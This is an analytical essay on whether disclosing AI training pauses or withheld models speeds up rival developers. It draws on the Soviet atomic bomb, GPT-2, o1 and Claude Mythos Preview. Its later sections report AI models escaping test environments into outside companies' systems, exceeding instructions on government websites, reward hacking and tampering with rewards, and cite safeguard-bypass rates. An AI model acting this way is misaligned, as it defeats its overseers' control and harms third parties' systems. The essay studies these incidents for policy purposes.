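The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. The New York Review of Books notes that the Americans took about as long, although the Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work and had stolen and published information to help them. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, adds that no country since has built a bomb faster than the Americans did. All of them knew a bomb was possible, so if Wiener was right that this knowledge is half the work, something else must have cancelled the advantage. Poorer countries with less industry would need longer anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that the knowledge was worthless.

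Historians disagree more about how much time the stolen method saved. Holloway believes it saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates of about two years. Gordin thinks the method mattered less than people suppose and that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb not much later without it. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can measure the saving, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work. Beria trusted neither his spies nor his scientists and set up parallel laboratories to check everything. But the Soviet designers copied the American bomb because they were in a hurry, which suggests they thought copying was quicker.

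Historians agree more about materials. The Soviet project had to find uranium before it could use its knowledge, and Gordin calls this its bottleneck. Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where its uranium would come from. It later had about 200,000 people mining in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospecting and mining at home. Kurchatov reckoned that a single find of 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By comparison, some people credit all the spies together with saving two years.

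These savings can't simply be added together, because a better method doesn't speed up a project that is waiting for uranium. Suppose the design takes two years, the materials take four, and the two can be done at the same time. If a spy halves the design time, the bomb still takes four years, but finding a year's worth of uranium cuts that to three. The work overlapped less neatly in the real projects, but the example helps explain how a great deal of stolen and published information could have had a modest effect on when a bomb was ready.

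Wellerstein thinks the scientists who insisted after the war that there was no secret left to keep were right if the purpose of secrecy was to preserve the monopoly forever. But Groves and the better-informed generals wanted to gain time and make the bomb more expensive for others to build. Guarding industrial know-how could do that even though anyone could study the underlying science. A secret pause would also be an attempt to gain time, so a rival's eventual success wouldn't prove that secrecy had failed.

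### What secrecy did to American forecasts

American officials had trouble estimating how long their secrecy was delaying a Soviet bomb. Groves, who knew the most, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. Scientists with less access to secrets tended to say about five years. In September 1948 the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet test at mid-1953.

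Gordin traces part of the confusion to secrecy. Groves's high estimate rested partly on his control of uranium, which he wasn't allowed to mention, so nobody could challenge it by asking whether there might be more uranium to find. When people looked, they found plenty. Groves was right about most of the obstacles but didn't account for Stalin's willingness to force an impoverished country to overcome them. An AI developer that pauses in secret would also have to estimate its lead while letting few people examine its reasons.

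The race for the hydrogen bomb began with an announcement. Stalin kept quiet about his atomic test, perhaps fearing an American attack before he had a stockpile, but the United States detected it and Truman announced it in September 1949. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists had recommended work on one the previous summer, but Beria had done nothing. Within days of Truman's announcement, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them in February. Nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb, so Truman hadn't shown that one was feasible, but his stated intention was enough to move a rival that was waiting to decide. Gordin thinks the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built one anyway.

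### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that the United States had the bomb and was willing to use it. A developer that announces a pause is saying it stopped because it is worried. Both reveal that something may be feasible, but a pause gives rivals less reason to fear the developer, while giving them some reason to worry about the capability itself. Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement isn't a precedent for a pause either, because he said the work would go ahead. The offer Stimson proposed would have been a real test, but the United States never made it.

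Secrecy kept the atomic bomb from most of Congress, the public and the Germans, but not from Stalin, the main rival, who had spies inside the project. Whether a secret AI pause would keep anything from rivals depends on whether they are more like the Soviets or the Germans. A foreign intelligence service may already know, as Kokotajlo expects. A smaller company with no spies is more like Germany in 1941, and silence might keep it from trying.

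Computing power may be to AI what uranium was to the bomb, in that a rival needs it before knowledge is of much use. The first American plan for international control, in 1946, proposed regulating uranium, and Gordin still thinks this is a better approach than guarding information. But matching an AI result takes less computing power each year as methods improve, while the first bomb-makers could not count on needing less uranium.

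The shortage of uranium also limits what we can learn from the Soviet case about how much time news can save. Stalin's scientists had to wait for mines and factories after they learned that a bomb was possible, so the knowledge could not save them much time. A leading AI company already owns data centres and employs people who have trained similar models. If it learned something it didn't already suspect, it could act on it within weeks.

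## What followed when AI developers announced dangerous models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and said it would withhold the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Outsiders had copied it by August. Rivals took about four months to match o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. By one measure, rivals took less than five months to come close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced and withheld in April 2026. An announcement speeds up a race only if rivals would otherwise have arrived later, which depends on what they already had. The short gaps alone therefore don't show that secrecy would have slowed rivals down.

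### GPT-2 and a published recipe

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 described the model's design, a larger version of an earlier published one, and explained how the company had gathered training text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI released a small version of the model but held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It began releasing larger versions in stages in May and released the full model in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

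Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had built a copy of GPT-2 using free computing time that Google gave researchers. He had planned to publish it but decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he didn't want to undermine the norm OpenAI was trying to set. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, released another copy. They had adapted code from another public project and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000.

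Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted in 2019 that the staged release had been much use, because the work was "very easily replicable". The copiers followed OpenAI's description, so the case is little evidence of what rivals can do when they know only that something is possible. Leahy's decision is more relevant to the dispute about announcements, because OpenAI's public reasons persuaded at least one imitator to hold back, which withholding the model secretly could not have done.

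### o1 and a hint

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Although OpenAI did not withhold the model, the case is useful because the company revealed the result but hid most of the method. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and that scores rose both with more of this training and with more time to reason. It gave few other details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead.

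Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished version, R1, with its weights. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to build R1. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it would use for R1, and by December it had a strong general model to apply it to. It still had to believe that doing much more of this kind of training would be worthwhile. DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer reasoning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar model in the same week as R1.

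This is better evidence than anything in the GPT-2 story for Wiener's claim about the value of knowing that a problem has an answer, because a rival acknowledged the influence in writing. It doesn't show how many months the hint saved. Rivals could also use o1 and study its answers, which they can't do with a withheld model.

### What Anthropic revealed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after a leak had revealed the model's existence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Over a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line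 of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

An attacker who finds a flaw also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take it over. Anthropic reported that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

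The announcement revealed that the capability existed, what kind it was and who had it. Anthropic said it was withholding the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The company kept its training methods private but attributed the hacking skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. A rival could conclude that it needed no special method and would eventually reach the same capability by building better programming models.

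Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches. A developer that wanted to disclose a pause later could use the same method to prove its date.

Anthropic gave chosen defenders access through Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners joined it, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software could also use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Google was also a launch partner, so at least one rival frontier developer could use the model that Anthropic was keeping from the public.

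The restrictions loosened over the year. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. A week later the company released a successor, Mythos 5. By August it was reserving Mythos for vetted organisations and had a version with cybersecurity safeguards, Claude Fable 5. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

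### How much of it was news

The developer Simon Willison pointed out that "Our model is too dangerous to release" is good advertising, although he expected that the caution was warranted this time. The lead maintainer of curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools. It had found one minor flaw in his code and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and its release did not cause a catastrophe.

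Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws and on exploiting them separately. On exploits, it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

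It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantages here were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

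Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and described a step up in a field that was already improving quickly (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, The Decoder reported. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed better than even the faster rate predicted.

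Any rival that followed these numbers already expected AI to get good at hacking. Rivals learned from the announcement that reliable exploit-writing had arrived sooner than the trend implied. This is evidence about feasibility, though it changes the expected date more than it changes what seemed possible.

### Reactions in China

Few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of reactions translated in the week of the announcement, described the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem". One technology outlet defended Anthropic's decision, arguing that only disclosing the threat could prompt defenders to act, while opening up the model could cause a catastrophe.

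A sister publication for company founders published a gloomier assessment. It described a scenario in which Anthropic sold protection to companies whose values it approved of, and warned that Chinese developers would find it harder to catch up. Trailing companies could train their own models on the outputs of the best models while those were on sale, but once developers stopped selling them, rivals would struggle even to learn how such models solved problems.

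China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC objected to Project Glasswing. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. But Chinese security firms could get neither the model nor its findings, so they would have to develop the technology themselves.

Being shut out of the defence gives a hesitant rival a motive to build its own model, apart from learning that one is feasible. Exclusion makes such a model more valuable to the rival, much as Hiroshima made the bomb more valuable to Stalin. If Chinese companies did speed up, the choice of partners may have contributed as much as the announcement. However, these were journalists and consultants, none of whom was setting a training budget.

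### The models that came after

Most of the comparisons use ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. The scores come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); from a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026); and from figures from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

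| Model | Developer and release | ExploitBench score | Comparison in the same set of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 40.7% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, 16 June | 21.4% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, 16 July | 32% | GLM-5.2, 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, 14 August | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |

GPT-5.5 is the easiest model to rule out as a response to Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI had reportedly finished the first and longest stage of training its next major model before the announcement, and GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. On one of CAISI's other hacking tests, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, 70.5% to 65.6%.

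GLM-5.2 caused more alarm because Z.ai published its weights. In tests by the security firm Semgrep, it performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model at finding flaws, and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, read a Wall Street Journal report as agreeing. CAISI, however, judged its overall ability to be well short of the best closed American models and about level with Opus 4.6, from February. Both assessments could be right, because Semgrep tested the ability to find flaws, which AISLE had said small models could already do, while ExploitBench measures what a model can do with a flaw once it has one.

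Kimi K3 was stronger but still far behind. It never managed to exploit a flaw in the browser software to run code of its choosing, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. The institutes also tested it in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker must cross in 32 steps and that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot may have trained it partly on the outputs of American models, which could explain its uneven profile. Announcing a withheld model doesn't give other developers any outputs to train on.

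On 14 August, four months after Anthropic publicly withheld a model, its Chinese competitor Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a warning about the model's hacking ability. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. These close scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable, since Epoch AI suspected in June that models had already reached the test's practical ceiling. The models differ more in how fast they write exploits. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

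On 29 September Anthropic said that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived" elsewhere. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in pointing out the dangers of open ones, but Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, also got its best result so far for an open-weight model from GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

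### The measured lag

The capability lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The institute takes an open model and looks for the earlier closed model that performs about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The institute gave the seven-month gap less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence. It also warned that the result doesn't predict how fast open models will match the jump made by Mythos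 Preview and GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model behind the estimate, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks after five months, which puts its release around April. The Mythos announcement came at about the same time, so it can't have sped up V4-Pro's development. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after the announcement, which left little time for the announcement to influence it. Most of the narrowing from 6–10 months to 4–7 therefore probably had other causes.

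The measured lag also depends on when the leading developer announces its model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equal one in September. If the developer announces its model in March, outsiders measure a lag of six months. If it waits until July, they measure a lag of two months, although neither company has worked any faster. Rivals will therefore seem to catch up faster when developers keep their models secret for longer.

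### Whether the announcement sped anyone up

To know the announcement's effect, we would have to compare when rivals caught up and when they would have done so without it. Nobody can observe the second date, but we can roughly estimate it from the trend before the announcement.

Adding the institute's lag of 4 to 7 months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November. GLM-5.3 appeared on 14 August, near the start of that range. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months" (Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). He already knew about the announcement, so his guess doesn't show what he would have predicted without it, but it suggests that a fast catch-up was not a surprise.

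That calculation may understate how much the announcement sped up open models. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models had kept to their old pace, they should have needed about seven months more than usual to match it, or 11 to 14 months in total, which would have taken until the spring of 2027. On Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in under five months. The announcement is one possible reason for the faster pace.

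On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, however, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview, so there is no burst of speed to explain. It scored level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview. In general ability, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's count. If news about hacking had set off a special effort, we might expect the gap in hacking to be smaller than the gap in general ability, but it is larger.

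Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to improve at this work, whereas Anthropic described the skill in Mythos Preview as a by-product. This suggests that Z.ai may have redirected part of its budget to pursue the skill deliberately. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's biggest gains over GLM-5.2 were in cybersecurity and in agentic coding (programming tasks it carries out by itself). The case for a deliberate pursuit would be stronger if coding had not also improved, because better coding could account for a good part of the better hacking.

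The size of the jump is also uncertain, because different organisations ran the ExploitBench tests that gave scores of 21% to 24% in June and 54% in August. Mythos 5 scored 78% in the figures Z.ai used and Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's, although Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 only modestly stronger. Some of that gap probably comes from the test set-up, which would raise the GLM-5.3 score as well.

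Better evidence could exist inside the companies. Z.ai's training plans from March and May would show whether it moved people and computing power to security work after 7 April. Its engineers might say what prompted the change, as DeepSeek did in its paper when it mentioned o1. Even then, the cause could be unclear, because GPT-5.5 was on public sale from April and demonstrated much the same thing, and customers were asking for security tools. An engineer who says "we saw what the Americans could do" may mean either model.

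The evidence so far is consistent with Anthropic's announcement having a modest effect on Z.ai and almost none on OpenAI. OpenAI was only weeks behind, so the announcement doesn't appear to have given away a secret that nobody else would have found for years. Announcing a capability that no other developer suspected could have a very different effect, but none of these cases involved one.

### What defenders did with the time

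By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

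Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on, and repairs to it went slowly. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as serious. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

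Anthropic could have offered most of this help in private, but it would have had to trust 50 organisations, each with many employees, not to reveal why they were suddenly patching so much. At the 2% risk of a leak per recipient used earlier, there would have been about a 64% chance of the news getting out, even if each organisation counted as one person. The public announcement also reached companies outside the programme. Anthropic says it spurred many of them to check their own software with models already on sale, and in three weeks customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws.

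Defenders had about four and a half months between the announcement and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Blanco cited Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model by 6 October. Five or six weeks is a short time to look, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

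## What the training pauses of 2026 revealed

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced five major pauses or delays, and they mainly blamed four of them on weak security or badly behaved models. Rivals can't learn that a new capability is feasible just from hearing that a developer's security is weak, but they may be able to work it out, depending on what went wrong.

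### Five announcements in four months

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more advanced, unreleased model, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two weeks had ended but while its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

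By then OpenAI had already announced a different delay. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model, and it published the news the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's safety policy, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It told the White House voluntarily and gave the story first to Axios, which published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Earlier that week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research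 to enhance security".

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems during three tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident days later. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had since paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside groups and, briefly, its own. It had also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks, and some were still out of use.

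OpenAI paused again in September after an internal research model gained limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October the company said it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, and that it now barred internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model.

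All five announcements named the company and gave a reason for the pause, and none explained how to build the model involved. They differed in whether they revealed that a dangerous capability existed and what kind it was.

| Pause or delay | When it began | When and how outsiders heard | What stopped | Stated reason | Dangerous capability disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | July | 18 August, company post | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | The July incident and Astra's possible rating | Hacking, by reference to Astra |
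| OpenAI, Astra | 7 August | 7 August, Axios and company post | Astra work below the new security standard; parts of its release | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Hacking |
| Anthropic, partial pause | After its July incidents | 31 August, company post | Hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Weak operational security and two alignment faults | Nothing new |
| OpenAI, second pause | After an incident on 20 September | 26 September, company statement | Training of its latest models | A model's unauthorised internet access | Nothing new |
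| Anthropic, next model | Planned start was November | 30 November, essay by Amodei | Pretraining until at least January | A higher standard of security and alignment | Nothing specific |

OpenAI announced the Astra delay within a day of reaching its conclusion, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each took weeks to announce the pauses that followed the July incidents. The argument for secrecy implies that the Astra delay should have been announced more slowly than the others, because it revealed a dangerous capability and they mostly did not. Companies may find it easier to admit that a model is too powerful than to admit that they lost control of one. But OpenAI had already admitted to the Hugging Face break-in in July, so embarrassment can't be the whole explanation.

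Anthropic's August post also described stops from months earlier. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the assigned task. In April, it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and, while checking them, found problems in more than 10%. The freeze overlapped with the public announcement of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was publicizing the model's skill at computer hacking while repairing its training system.

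### Capability pauses and control pauses

A capability pause happens when a developer finds or suspects that a model can do something dangerous. A control pause happens when a developer doubts that it can contain its models, monitor them, protect their weights or get them to behave. Of the five pauses, only the Astra delay is clearly a capability pause.

The distinction describes why a developer stops, but it may be of little help in predicting when the developer will start again. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. In the same post, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra still had the capability that had caused the delay, and OpenAI ended the delay because it thought its controls were now sufficient for that capability.

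On 18 August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. It added that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made the work more urgent. Rivals could learn more from that phrase than from the news that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks.

Disclosing a control failure can help other developers without helping attackers much. Anthropic reported that flawed training environments contributed disproportionately to misbehaviour, especially environments where a model could cheat or that it could not solve honestly. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Any rival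 could respond by checking its own environments, without knowing anything about Anthropic's next model.

In September Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. This disclosure is probably as useful to other developers as any of the technical findings, because it gives those who rely on similar checks a reason to doubt a clean result.

Announcing a control pause carries its own risk, because admitting weak security can attract thieves. OpenAI also disclosed that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Rivals can use that figure to budget for similar monitoring, or to estimate how much computing power they would save by skipping it.

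### What a rival could work out from a control failure

A model must be good at hacking to break out of a well-built test environment, so some control failures reveal hacking ability. In August, ABC News pointed out that OpenAI's July incident was the only recently reported case of a model escaping a closed test. In the others, someone had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. Anthropic said the models in its own July incidents "had no need to 'hack out' of anything".

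Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's unreleased model is far better at hacking than any model on sale. If a model that good has a 10% chance of breaking out of a sealed test, and an ordinary one has a 1% chance, a breakout raises the rival's estimate to 91%. If staff had left an outside connection open, the chances of an incident might be 10% and 5%, and an incident would raise the estimate only to 67%. Rivals therefore learn a good deal from how a control failure happened, and developers usually have to explain how it happened if they want anyone to learn from the failure.

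The September incident falls between these cases. Reuters attributed the model's access to a configuration error, which suggests the model needed less skill than it would have to escape a properly configured environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch also failed, but that failure is evidence about the company's engineering and could have happened with a mediocre model.

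Most of this information came from the incident reports. Once rivals knew about the Hugging Face break-in, the pause added little, because a responsible company would pause after such an incident whether its models were exceptional or ordinary. By then, the pause's likelihood ratio, in the sense used earlier, was close to 1. A developer that has already disclosed an accident reveals almost nothing more about its capabilities by disclosing that it paused.

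OpenAI had no accident to report with Astra, so the news was the announcement of the delay. Rivals learned from it that OpenAI had a model that might attack well-defended systems without help, and that its recent gains were in hacking and autonomous programming. They had known since April that Mythos Preview could do much of this, so they probably learned more about OpenAI than about what was possible.

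OpenAI revealed far more when it prepared to release Astra. In its September post, the company said the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser test on which Mythos 5 had scored 78%, according to Z.ai. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less computation. During the test, it also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI had left most of this out of its August announcement, and it gave the details in September to show customers and regulators why the safeguards were necessary.

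Announcements also revealed timetables, which are useful to a competitor even without technical details. OpenAI disclosed that its largest run was on hold, and later that it had restarted on 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its next model would not begin pretraining before January. A company a few weeks behind could see either date as a chance to catch up. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's planned delay. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest American rival.

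### Amodei's denial

By November, readers had good reason to assume that an AI company pauses because something has gone wrong. Amodei tried to head off that assumption. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

A company that had suffered a break-in might also deny it, so the denial needs some support. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. It also had outside evaluators working inside the company with "employee-like access", as Johnson reported, and many employees who could contradict a lie. These facts make a false denial riskier than it would be for a closed private company, though they don't prove that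 this one is true.

Even if Amodei was truthful in ruling out incidents, he did not rule out an alarming forecast of what the next model would be able to do. He said the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time, which implies that he expected the model to be more dangerous than the current ones. Readers already had a reason to believe this, because METR had estimated only weeks before that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. A rival could reasonably conclude that nothing had escaped or been stolen, and that Anthropic expected a much more capable model. But every frontier developer expects its next model to be better, so this is weak evidence about any particular capability.

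Denials also change how people will interpret silence later. Suppose that 60 of 100 pauses follow an incident and 40 do not. If no company ever comments, the chance that a given pause followed an incident is 60%. If half of the companies with nothing to hide deny an incident, 80 pauses remain without a denial, and 60 of those followed incidents, so the chance rises to 75% for a company that says nothing. If all the companies with nothing to hide issue denials, silence reveals an incident. A developer that wants to hide an incident during a future pause would therefore have to refuse to comment even when it has nothing to hide. Anthropic made that harder for itself, and perhaps for its competitors, by denying an incident in November.

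### How outsiders read the pauses

News reports often misreported what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI's two-week pause was already over when ABC News wrote in August that the company "would pause" some training. Johnson's report on Anthropic opened by saying the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. The six-week pause applied to pretraining a later model, and the delayed releases were a separate decision.

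The September pause caused more serious confusion about its cause. OpenAI announced it only hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) connected the two events in the headline *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. But TechSpot reported that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the separate incident of 20 September. A rival's engineers would read the incident report, while most voters and many lawmakers would see only the headline. The public, whom an announcement is supposed to inform, may therefore learn less from it than the rivals a developer would prefer not to tell.

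Some commentators read too much into Altman's wording. He wrote in August that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned, and Altman did tell another journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one set of tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and wanted to sell the model.

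Anthropic's public position shifted during August. On the 14th it argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and Axios presented Anthropic and OpenAI as diverging. But Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, so that pause had probably begun by then. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out the contrast in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The two statements may be compatible, since pausing some environments is a smaller step than pausing a model. Still, anyone comparing the companies in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had paused anything.

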